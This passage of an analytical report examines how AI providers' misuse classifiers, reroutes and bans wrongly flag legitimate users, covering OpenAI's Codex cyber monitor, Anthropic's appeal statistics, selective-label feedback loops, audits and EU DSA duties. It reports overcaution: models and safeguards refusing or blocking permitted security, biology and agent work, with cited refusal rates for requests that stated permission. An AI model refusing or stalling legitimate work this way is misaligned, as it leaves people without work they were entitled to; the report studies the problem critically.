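The overall reduction can also differ from the reduction in each product. In a hypothetical case where fallbacks fell from 900 to 90 in a chat product and from 100 to 60 in a coding product, the total would fall by 85%, but people using the coding product would see a reduction of only 40%. Similarly, if biology accounted for one in five fallbacks, cutting biology fallbacks by 85% would reduce the total by only 17%.

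The number of fallbacks is also a rough measure of how many answers they affect. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, so a single fallback can lead to Opus writing the next fifty answers. If the user switches back, the request that caused the first fallback may still be in the conversation and cause a second.

Fallbacks may not drop as much in real traffic as in a test. Biology students who gave up on Fable 5 in June could return once it answers their questions, and some of their new requests will be flagged. Fallbacks could then rise again even though the classifier is no worse. A provider can avoid this confusion by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests before an update.

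The 85% figure is for Fable 5 in early August. Anthropic has since replaced that model with Fable 5.1 and then with the current version, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic can also retune a classifier at any time without releasing a new model.

### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex users

OpenAI had similar trouble four months before Fable 5 launched. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, described the coding model as the first that OpenAI was treating as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it monitored conversations and sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

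At first, some users had to discover this for themselves. In *Ask HN: GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, a subscriber wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower on the afternoon of 12 February. They turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. They later wrote that the rerouting had returned, even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI. The log is convincing evidence of a switch, but the subscriber didn't say what the work involved, so we can't tell whether the flag was wrong. Other users blamed a bug that they believed OpenAI had since fixed.

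A user in OpenAI's developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* posted what appears to be the company's own explanation. According to that post, OpenAI planned to add notices to all versions of Codex to tell users when it had rerouted them, and affected users could regain access by verifying their identity.

The notices existed by late April, but mistaken flags continued. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for developers, describes dozens of reported false positives. People set off the classifier by working on login code, reading network protocols and debugging software containers. One user was redesigning a user interface and had asked nothing about security. OpenAI staff thanked that user and said the report would help them tune the classifier. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from an account until the user got verified or the restriction expired.

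These reports come from people who noticed a problem and complained, so we can't tell from them what share of users OpenAI wrongly flagged. In its current API documentation, OpenAI says it expects "only a small portion of traffic" to be affected, but that documentation covers later models and separate safeguards from those in Codex. Even if the same is true of Codex, a small portion of all traffic could include a large portion of the requests from someone who writes login systems for a living.

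Both companies ended up telling users when a safeguard had intervened. Anthropic had done so for biology and cybersecurity from the start, but it repeated OpenAI's mistake four months later by hiding its limits on AI development. Those limits were harder to detect because Fable 5 still answered under its own name, only less helpfully, while a Codex user could find the substitute model's name in a log.

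### Classifiers that read the policy

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex has two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether a message is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model decides which part of OpenAI's cybersecurity policy applies, such as low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or harmful action. OpenAI describes this second model as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model with downloadable weights that takes a written policy and the content to be judged as input.

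The main advantage of a model like gpt-oss-safeguard is that staff can change a rule without retraining the model. When Anthropic narrowed its ban on campaign material in 2025, staff using a model that reads the written policy could have edited the relevant paragraph and applied the new rule the same day. Classifying by policy category also helps reviewers see which rule led to a block.

Reading a policy for every message takes more time and computing power than computing a simple score, so OpenAI's fast first stage makes sense. But a message that the first stage misses never reaches the policy reader. OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, so up to one in ten such messages could go unexamined.

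OpenAI tested the second stage on difficult examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand. Recall is the share of restricted cases that the model caught:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

More than three in five of the prompts the classifier flagged, and about three in four of the answers it flagged, were acceptable under the policy. OpenAI accepted this low precision to catch as many dangerous cases as possible, but warned that false positives create more work for reviewers and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

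The test is a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use. OpenAI built it from borderline cases and from misuse that an earlier version had missed, which makes the monitor look worse than it would on typical requests. But restricted requests are much rarer in real traffic than in a test like this, which lowers precision. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

OpenAI also paid for a search for restricted content that the monitor would let through. Testers spent 2,151 hours on the search and submitted 279 reports, of which 132 were genuine misses, each confirmed by two expert labellers. OpenAI can use these known failures in future tests, but can't calculate a miss rate from them because nobody counted how many examples the testers tried.

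OpenAI noted that the policy had changed since those tests, so the labels and results applied to an earlier version. A provider that uses a policy-reading model may therefore avoid retraining, but it still has to relabel its test cases and retest the model after each policy change. It also has to write the policy clearly. OpenAI acknowledged that experts can disagree about borderline cases even when they share the same categories, and a model has no better way to resolve an ambiguous sentence in the policy.

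A provider could combine the two approaches by giving a changed rule to a policy-reading model immediately, then using that model to relabel the training examples for a faster classifier. If 300 of 10,000 labels changed, people could check all 300 before retraining the classifier. They should also check a random sample of the other 9,700, in case the model missed examples that the new rule was meant to cover.

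## Learning from users who were wrongly flagged

Flagged users are the people most likely to know that a flag was wrong, and their appeals can reveal mistakes that no test set contains. But few of them appeal, and some who do were misusing the system, so a provider that learns only from appeals gets a distorted picture of its errors.

### From a flag to a corrected label

A detector flags an account, the provider takes action and tells the user, the user appeals, and a reviewer decides. If the flag was wrong, someone should correct the reference set.

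OpenAI describes how it flags users and handles appeals, but not how it learns from users who were wrongly flagged. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the company's detection methods and its measures, which range from warnings to closing an account. The company says it "may notify" the user with reasons, so some users may hear nothing. Users can appeal by email or through support, and OpenAI reverses the measure if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 adds that human agents review appeals against closed accounts and that people periodically check the classifiers' output.

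OpenAI says its teams keep refining their tools, so successful appeals may well lead to better detectors, but it doesn't describe how. Anthropic publishes the number of bans it overturns without explaining what happens to those cases. If wrongly flagged cases never reach the reference set, the provider restores one account, but the detector flags the next person for the same reason.

Reviewers also need to record why they overturned a ban. Google let people back into Antigravity while keeping its rule against outside tools, so labelling their past activity as legitimate would have been a mistake. Only reversals that correct an error should go through the approval process for changing the reference set.

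A mass suspension at OpenAI shows how the process can fail after a known error. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status log, records that OpenAI was dealing with wrongly suspended accounts on 5 June 2026 and had restored them by the next morning. But on OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked in *Account Deactivated* why the company was still rejecting appeals, and staff replied that anyone still locked out should open a support ticket. In another thread, also called *Account Deactivated* (2026), a user reported that OpenAI had admitted an error and promised to restore access but had never done so.

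Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained that users who waited got their accounts back, while those who had appealed quickly and been rejected stayed banned. OpenAI staff replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it by hand, so the ban may have been correct. But staff confirmed that support could not reopen a final decision. A provider that discovers a faulty detector should recheck every appeal it rejected while the fault lasted, because the reviewers may have trusted the same faulty evidence.

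### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes its counts every six months. The latest are in its *Transparency Hub* (2026), and the earlier ones are from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
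| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while overturned bans grew 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or corrected one large error in bulk. It doesn't break the figures down, so there is no way to tell which.

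The periods may not be strictly comparable either. In the two 2025 editions, Anthropic described bans for breaches of its usage policy. Since January 2026 it has also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Some of the growth in bans could come from counting more kinds of ban, though Anthropic doesn't say it changed its method.

Appeals can't establish how many bans were wrongful, because users did not appeal about 11 million of the 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. The 10.6% overturn rate on appeals is therefore not a false-positive rate. Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, and every appeal concerned a ban from the same period, the share of wrongful bans could be anywhere from 0.4% (the 42,000 overturned bans), if all the unappealed bans were right, to 97%, if they were all wrong.

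Nobody should believe the upper figure, but much less extreme assumptions still give very different answers. Here are two invented possibilities that both produce 42,000 overturned bans:

| | Users appeal readily | Users rarely appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 30% | 5% |
| Those appeals that succeed | 80% | 50% |
| Wrongful bans | 175,000 | 1.68 million |
| Share of all bans | 1.5% | 15% |

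A single rate would also mix very different kinds of ban. If a spammer's script opened a million accounts, banning them all was probably right, and the spammer probably won't appeal each ban. Those bans would lower the average error rate even if a separate detector was wrong about half the scientists it flagged. Many flags also lead to a blocked request or a fallback instead of a ban, so these figures don't include them.

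Reviewers can repeat a detector's mistake. Suppose they follow a rule that any account active all night must be shared by several people. They would reject every appeal from users running permitted overnight agents, and the zero success rate for those appeals would make the detector seem perfect.

### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, where an earlier decision determines which cases anyone learns the truth about. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term in machine learning to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and a closely related idea in medicine, verification bias, to 1983.

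Suppose a hospital has a quick test and an expensive scan, and it scans only patients whose quick test is positive. The quick test catches 80 of 100 sick patients. The other 20 never get a scan, so every patient with a confirmed illness in the hospital's records had a positive quick test, and the test appears to catch 100% of cases. Similarly, if a provider investigates only flagged accounts, every misuser it confirms will have been flagged, however many others it missed.

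*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing labels that exist but are hidden from those that are created only if the system accepts the person. A banned account's past activity was either legitimate or not, and a careful reviewer may be able to find out which. But nobody can observe what the user would have done the next month, because the ban prevented it.

Bail is the standard example of the second kind. A judge can learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only by releasing them. Computer scientists study this problem as *apple tasting*. The name dates from 1992 and refers to someone sorting apples, who can find out whether one is good only by biting it. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses which item to judge next but gets no feedback after predicting a 0.

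Feedback can also arrive late. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) deals with a system that decides which facts about a user to remember. The system gets no feedback on whether a fact it skipped would have been useful, and a fact it stored counts as unused until a later conversation needs it. Similarly, an account that a provider leaves open seems harmless until misuse comes to light, perhaps months later.

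Retraining a model only on the cases it accepted can make it more confident without teaching it anything about the cases it rejected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only one of two kinds of case, and all the accepted cases turn out well. Retraining on them pushes the model's setting to the highest value allowed.

A provider can create a similar loop by rebuilding its baseline after a round of bans. Suppose the detector flags any use below 0.1% of traffic, and a new kind of agent accounts for 0.08%. Without bans, its use would double every quarter, so it should reach 0.16% by the next rebuild and stop causing flags. But if the provider bans half of the agent's users before then, the new baseline again puts it at 0.08% and the flags continue. This can repeat every quarter because the banned users no longer produce the activity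 that would have shown how common the agent had become.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* explores one possible remedy, which is to have another model predict the missing labels. But a model trained on accepted users may guess badly about banned ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which analysts can calculate an exact answer instead of a range. First, every kind of case must have some chance of being examined. Second, among cases that look alike in the records, the choice of which to examine must be unrelated to the true label. Appeals probably fail the second condition, because users who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

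### Feedback loops in predictive policing

The best-known analysis of such a loop concerns software that sends police to areas where it predicts crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a town with one officer and two neighbourhoods. Each day the officer visits one neighbourhood, chosen at random with odds based on past crime records. Any crime the officer finds there is added to the records and raises the chance of another visit, while crime in the other neighbourhood goes unrecorded that day.

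Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other. The second neighbourhood should get about 52% of the visits, but once it gets 60%, it produces about 62% of the new records, which brings still more visits. In the long run, the officer goes only to that neighbourhood. If the two crime rates are identical, the final split depends on chance and the starting records, so the software never detects that the neighbourhoods are the same.

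Ensign and colleagues also simulated the process with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. The busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the police, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

Their correction accounts for how often the officer visits each area. If 90% of visits go to one area and 10% to the other, the officer would find nine times as many crimes in the first even if crime rates were equal. The software can therefore discard 90% of the records from the first area and 10% from the second, or give each record less weight the more often its area is visited. With this change, the Oakland model settled close to the correct shares. A simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, also fluctuated around the right level, though it remained noisy.

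An AI provider could make the same mistake with its reviewers. Suppose they spend 90% of their time on overnight agents and 10% on chat accounts, and confirm 90 cases of misuse among the agents and 10 among the chat accounts. The rate per hour is the same for both, but a provider that assigns next month's hours by raw counts will keep spending most of them on agents.

The correction would also improve the baseline in the earlier example. If the provider has banned half of an agent's users, it can count each remaining user twice when it estimates how popular the agent is.

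The comparison has limits. Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents' reports reflected true crime rates, which they acknowledge is often false. Appeals to an AI provider are even less like independent reports, because only people it has already acted against can file them. Complaints from scam victims are closer to independent reports, since a victim can report an account that no detector flagged.

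### Random audits

An audit can uncover labels that exist but remain hidden. The provider draws flagged accounts by chance, whether or not their users appealed, and has people examine each one carefully. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 flagged accounts and find that 120 were legitimate. The estimated error rate is 12%, with a 95% margin of about

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. If the provider flagged 50,000 accounts over the same period, between about 5,000 and 7,000 were probably legitimate.

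This is the error rate among flags, so precision is 88%, and it differs from the share of legitimate users who get flagged. If the provider has 10 million legitimate users, 6,000 wrong flags affect only 0.06% of them. Both figures matter, because a provider could truthfully advertise the 0.06% while one in eight of its flags was wrong.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which accounts were sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers mistake a quarter of the legitimate accounts for misuse, the sample contains 160 legitimate accounts rather than the 120 they found, and the error rate is 16%. Reviewers should therefore work without knowing the original decision, and some cases should go to a second reviewer who knows the language or profession involved. Mixing in unflagged accounts would also help, since a reviewer who knows that every case was flagged may expect to find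 misuse.

An overall audit gives only a rough error rate for small groups. If 20 of the 1,000 accounts use Amharic and 5 of those flags were wrong, the measured error rate for Amharic is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%. Sampling extra Amharic cases and giving them lower weights, as in the reference set, would narrow that range.

Unequal weights also help find missed misuse. *PinSieve* (2026) describes how Pinterest uses them when it checks content quality. Its system sends suspicious items to reviewers and passes the rest automatically, except for a random share that people audit. Each audited item gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection.

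Suppose reviewers find 90 bad items among those the system sent to them. They also audit 1% of the items that passed automatically and find 2 more. Each of those 2 stands for about 100 similar items, so the system missed about 200:

miss rate = 200 ÷ (200 + 90) = 69%

Without the weights, the miss rate would seem to be 2 ÷ 92, or about 2%. The 69% estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two missed cases. Pinterest limits extreme weights so that a single case can't dominate the result, and reports the unweighted figure as a secondary check.

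### Letting some flags through

An audit can't reveal what a blocked user would have done next. To learn that, the provider has to leave some flagged accounts open.

Suppose a detector flags 10,000 accounts a month for suspected bulk advertising. The provider picks 5% of them at random, leaves those 500 accounts alone and reviews them after 30 days. If 300 turn out to be ordinary businesses and 200 are spammers, about 60% of the flags are wrong, give or take 4 points. To learn this, the provider lets 200 spammers stay active for an extra month.

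The draw should treat linked accounts as one. Otherwise, a spammer with 100 accounts could expect about five of them to get through every time. The provider should also record each account's chance of selection, which it needs to weight the results correctly.

This kind of experiment is unacceptable for grave risks. If 1 in 500 flagged biology requests is misuse, as in the earlier invented example, letting through 5% of 10,000 such requests would release 500 answers and help about one misuser. If helping that person is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking someone, the harm far outweighs the benefit to the other 499 people.

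Experts can still audit a random sample of the blocked requests without releasing any answers. They would judge what people asked for without learning what those people would have done with the answers. The provider has to accept that gap, although verified access can narrow it. Fallback also preserves more information than a ban, since the provider can see whether the user's later requests look like coursework or something more worrying.

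### Users who leave and misusers who appeal

Many wrongly flagged users never complain. They may reword the request, split it into smaller pieces or, like the engineer whose security work Claude blocked, move to another company's model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* considers both missing labels and the way people change their behaviour in response to a model.

Suppose weekly flags fall from 1,000 to 400 after an update. This could happen because 600 misusers gave up, or because 300 legitimate users left and 300 misusers learned to word their requests differently. The provider can't tell which from the number of flags alone, so it may wrongly conclude that the update deterred misuse.

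A small experiment could separate some of these effects by randomly letting through some users with low-risk flags and blocking the others. Suppose 70% of those let through are still active a month later, compared with 40% of those blocked. The block has then driven away about 30% of the blocked users. If reviewers label accounts in both groups using activity from before the flag, they can estimate how many of the lost users were legitimate. The provider could also show blocked users a button for reporting a mistake, and contact a random sample of those who didn't press it.

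Misusers also have reasons to appeal, especially when appealing is free. Suppose a provider bans a million accounts and 2% of the bans are wrong. If 30% of the wrongly banned users appeal, they file 6,000 appeals. If 3% of the misusers appeal, they file 29,400. About 17% of appealed bans are then wrong, compared with 2% of all bans, so appeals deserve attention even though about five out of six come from misusers.

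If a provider relabelled every appealed case as legitimate, misusers could train its detector not to flag them. Reviewers should check each claim against the account's activity and look for groups of accounts that submit the same story. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process, for example by submitting "manifestly unfounded" notices. Such penalties can save reviewers' time, but they may discourage honest users who have already been punished from appealing.

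### Complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services, turns some of these steps into duties. According to the final text from the Council of the EU (2022), the duties depend on the kind of service:

| Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Publish yearly reports on moderation, including complaints, reversals and possible error rates of automated tools (Article 15) | Providers of online intermediary services, except most small firms |
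| Give affected users specific reasons, say whether automated tools were involved, and explain how to challenge the decision (Article 17) | Hosting services |
| Offer free complaints for at least six months, with qualified staff supervising the decisions (Article 20) | Online platforms, except most small firms |
| Engage with an outside dispute body if the user chooses one (Article 21) | Online platforms, except most small firms |

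Hosting services don't have to give reasons for removing deceptive bulk advertising. Decisions by the outside dispute bodies aren't binding, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop handling complaints from people who often file clearly unfounded ones.

The law was written mainly for shared content, and it is unclear how much of a chatbot it covers. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the law's scope and that the official reporting forms don't always suit such a service. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August because of its search function. That function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

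Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the extra duties, including independent audits and data access for researchers, start in January 2027, and that the status of the chat function remains unsettled. Article 20 applies to online platforms, so the designation as a search engine doesn't by itself give someone banned from ordinary chat a right to complain under that article.

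The EU's implementing regulation, reproduced by the legal site Lexaris, includes reporting forms on which providers must give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated tools. Appeals can't supply these figures. OpenAI's report for 2024, which predates the forms, gave no error rate for account bans. OpenAI said that the violations behind the bans were typically identified through manual review, and that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. That improvement doesn't show how often OpenAI banned an account by mistake.

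For 2025, OpenAI filled in the standard forms and published a covering letter. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counted warnings as suspensions of service, so its suspension figures can include people who never lost access. OpenAI's main *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but, unlike Anthropic's, no headline count of bans or appeals.

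Social media companies have more experience with these duties, and users who appeal to them win far more often. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 among very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

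Anthropic's 10.6% is close to YouTube's rate, but the comparison means little. Most of these appeals concern posts, videos or products, and each company decides what counts as a complaint. YouTube also accounted for most of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed for clearly unfounded complaints. YouTube's low success rate could reflect good first decisions, strict reviewers or many frivolous complaints.

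Outside dispute bodies provide a more independent check, but few cases reach them. Maynard counted 7,770 decided disputes in the same half-year, of which 85.5% went against the platform. People with strong cases may be more likely to persist, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary decisions. Some rulings also rest on limited evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account-suspension cases, platforms don't provide the content it needs for an independent review. A ruling made without that content is a poor label for retraining a detector, even if it restores someone's account.

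The official data also has flaws. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight large platforms' first reports in the standard format. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their entries in the EU's public database of decisions. X took a median of 30.9 days to send its decisions to that database, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually sent theirs the same day.

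## The risk of freezing past norms

Appeals and audits can correct mistakes about what people did, but not about what they never tried because they expected a block. If enough people hold back, a provider's picture of ordinary use could stay the same for years while its records seem to confirm it. The argument has four steps:

1. A baseline records what early users did.
2. The provider makes departures from it costly, through flags, blocks or higher prices.
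3. People avoid those departures.
4. Later data contain few of them, so the provider concludes that hardly anyone wants them.

### How much evidence there is

Providers base their usage limits on early habits. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025, it estimated that they would affect less than 5% of users "based on current usage patterns" (*New Weekly Usage Limits for Claude Code Subscription Users*). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had designed its plans around conversation, with a person typing questions and reading the answers. An OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at API prices in a full day, while the Max subscription cost $200 a month. These limits restrict the quantity of use rather than detect misuse, but a misuse detector's baseline also comes from records of past usage.

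There is also good evidence that departing from past norms leaves users worse off. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that in early April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people run outside agents on flat-rate subscriptions and charged them by usage instead. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that in January Anthropic tightened its safeguards against outside programs posing as Claude Code, and its abuse filters then banned some accounts by mistake. The company said it was reversing those bans.

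There is less evidence that people then give up. After the April change, some OpenClaw users looked into running models on their own computers. When Anthropic revised the rules in May, people replying to one of its product managers claimed they were switching to Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). But people who say they are leaving may not leave, and these reports don't count how many did. People may also keep using chatbots despite their worries. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants worried that chatbots might censor information about abortion and contraception in some states. They still used chatbots for reproductive health questions, and sometimes preferred them to health professionals.

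The last step is mostly inference. The closest research is about beliefs rather than blocked uses. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which an AI learns opinions from its users and they learn them back, each side treating the other as an independent source. In the model, 100 users and one AI settle on a false belief if each side discounts the other's confidence by less than a factor of ten. A provider would make a similar mistake if it treated traffic shaped by its own blocks as independent evidence of what people want. The paper also found that in the WildChat conversations, the diversity of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases diversity rose over time. But new versions also change what a model can do, and a narrower range of concepts doesn't show that anyone was deterred.

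A usage cap can make an old norm look current. A provider might cap agent time at 40 hours a week because 95% of subscribers use less. A year later, 20% might use more than 40 hours if they could, but the logs would contain no one above 40. If the provider then recalculated the level that covers 95% of subscribers, it would get 40 again and keep the cap. It could avoid this by tracking the share of subscribers who reach the cap, which would have risen from 5% to 20%. Even that measure would miss people who cancelled or never signed up because of the cap.

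Anthropic's limits did not freeze. In May 2026, about six weeks after it excluded outside agents from flat-rate plans, the company let subscribers use them again with a separate monthly credit. It also raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% that month (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). OpenClaw had many vocal users and a rival company eager to attract them. A use with a few hundred scattered users has neither, so it could stay blocked for much longer.

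### When "normal" starts to mean "right"

A provider that finds few overnight agents in its logs has learned that they are rare. Calling them abnormal also suggests that something is wrong with them. The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem examined the same ambiguity in medicine in *The Normal and the Pathological*, an essay from the early 1950s. He observed that "normal" sometimes means the average of a measured trait and sometimes an ideal, and that the two meanings are always linked.

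Canguilhem wanted to keep anomaly separate from illness. An anomaly starts as just a difference and becomes an illness only in relation to a particular environment and way of life. An unusual trait can also spread through a species until "the exception becomes the rule". The London Review of Books, in a review of an earlier book of his, summarised his view that health is not a matter of being close to the average.

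His biology doesn't provide a test for AI use, though. Of living things, he wrote, "What decides the value of a form is what becomes of it." A successful scam also spreads, but that doesn't make it legitimate. He reports a more useful idea from several medical writers, who wanted to compare patients with their own past rather than with a statistical average. By that standard, an account that has always written in Amharic would look normal, but a bookkeeper running a coding agent for the first time would still look odd. The method therefore helps people with rare but steady habits more than people whose habits change.

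In *The Taming of Chance* (1990), the philosopher Ian Hacking traces the most common modern meaning of "normal" to the 1820s, when European governments began publishing large quantities of population statistics. He credits Auguste Comte with expressing a tension between the normal as the existing average and the normal as a perfection people might reach. Hacking also describes a feedback effect. Few of us want to be pathological, so most of us "try to make ourselves normal, which in turn affects ...". AI users who learn that a provider considers their work abnormal might respond in the same way, which would make the old baseline look more accurate.

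One of Anthropic's current rules shows how easily a description of average use can turn into a standard. Under the heading "Acceptable use" in *Legal and compliance*, a page of terms for Claude Code, the company writes that the advertised limits of its personal plans "assume ordinary, individual usage". This is a forecast, and exceeding it is not wrong, but a subscriber could reasonably read it as a condition because it appears under that heading. On the same page, the company also describes subscription sign-in as "designed to support ordinary use".

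Most of the restrictions on the page are specific, such as the ban on developers routing their customers' requests through personal subscriptions. But the page doesn't define "ordinary", so someone who runs five agents overnight can't tell whether they are unusual or in breach of the terms. The answer could also change as other people's habits change, even if Anthropic doesn't edit the page. In May the company defended its new credit system by saying it should support how the majority of people use Claude. That is a sensible basis for dividing scarce capacity, but it doesn't show that the minority's use is wrong.

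### Nissenbaum's test for new practices

Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, has a theory of privacy that favors established norms but allows them to change. *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2010) calls it *contextual integrity*. The theory holds that people have a right to expect information about them to flow according to the norms of the setting, such as a hospital, a school or an election. Each norm specifies whose information it is, who sends and receives it, what type it is and on what conditions it is shared. For instance, a patient may tell a doctor about symptoms in confidence, but passing that information to an employer breaks the norm.

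A new practice that changes any of these five elements starts with a presumption against it. An evaluator then asks who gains and loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. For example, doctors depart from strict confidentiality when they report certain infectious diseases to health officials. Nissenbaum finds this acceptable because it supports the aims of healthcare, not as a general trade between patients' interests and everyone else's.

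Without that second stage, Nissenbaum conceded, her theory would be "inherently conservative". *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) argues against always siding with established norms, because many new flows of information may be highly beneficial and because a theory that never questioned existing norms could describe them but not judge them. She still starts by favouring established norms because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She anticipates the objection that norms often survive because they suit powerful people, and hopes that careful evaluation would expose this "tyranny of convention" too.

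That reason for the presumption is much weaker for a baseline of AI use. Doctors have promised confidentiality for centuries, and patients, courts and hospitals have had time to argue about its limits. A baseline may be a year old, and nobody negotiated it. It records what early customers happened to do with the products available at the time.

The result of Nissenbaum's test also depends on who carries it out. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a legal critique, argues that if courts adopted the theory, its complexity would favour corporations over the individuals who sue them. An AI provider has an even greater advantage over a flagged user, since it holds the logs, writes the rules and decides appeals.

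Suppose a clinic has an AI agent read patients' messages overnight and put the urgent ones at the top of a nurse's list. The patients still send information about their own symptoms, but the AI provider is a new recipient, and the conditions of sharing may also change if the provider keeps the messages. Under the test, the presumption is therefore against the agent.

With the agent, the nurse might read a message about chest pain at seven in the morning instead of at noon. But the agent might also put an emergency at the bottom of the list, and patients who fear outside readers might leave out embarrassing symptoms. Nissenbaum warns that frightened patients may lie to doctors or avoid them, which would undermine the purpose of the setting. The clinic could reasonably accept the agent if a trial on old messages showed that it found urgent cases at least as well as staff do and a contract kept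 the messages confidential.

Whether a job is acceptable can depend on small technical details, such as where it runs. In Anthropic's set-up for US health privacy law, its agreement on patient data covers Claude Code running locally but not in cloud sessions. The same overnight job might therefore be acceptable on the clinic's own computer but not in the cloud, and an anomaly score based on the time of day would miss the difference.

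Contextual integrity is a theory of information flows, so providers can't use it to judge whether an agent uses too much capacity or whether a sales message is really phishing. They could still borrow its procedure for such cases, starting with caution and dropping it if evidence about a use's purpose and effects warrants that.

### Who pays for an outdated baseline

When people start using AI late, their use is compared with a baseline built from earlier users' habits. Most early users of Claude Code were programmers, so a sales manager's first long run may look unlike anything in that baseline. Late adopters can also miss a period when heavy use was tolerated. Early in 2026, users could connect OpenClaw to a $20 Claude plan and use it heavily at a flat price, but by mid-April they had to pay by the amount used.

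Time may not solve the problem for speakers of less-served languages, because a use that is common among them can stay too rare overall to enter the baseline. If they switch to another company's model, the provider also loses the examples it needs to improve.

People without recognised credentials have trouble proving that their work is legitimate. The students in the cyber-defence competition had permission to do what they asked about, but the models could not check it. Campbell and colleagues found that, among requests containing attack terms, the models refused 50.0% of those that stated permission and 28.7% of those that didn't. A volunteer who studies scams to warn neighbours is likely to have the same problem, since no professional body certifies that work.

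Agents could make this worse, because a person can reword a refused request but an automated agent may stop. With the study's 2024 models, an agent that had to analyse malware and then secure the affected system would have had about a 63% chance of being refused at least once, assuming refusals on the two tasks were independent.

### The case for holding firm

The rule behind Fable 5's broad biology blocks is based on how serious a missed misuse would be, so it supports starting with strict limits for the gravest harms. But it doesn't justify blocking overnight coding, where a missed misuse is usually far less serious. Even in biology, Anthropic narrowed its restrictions within two months.

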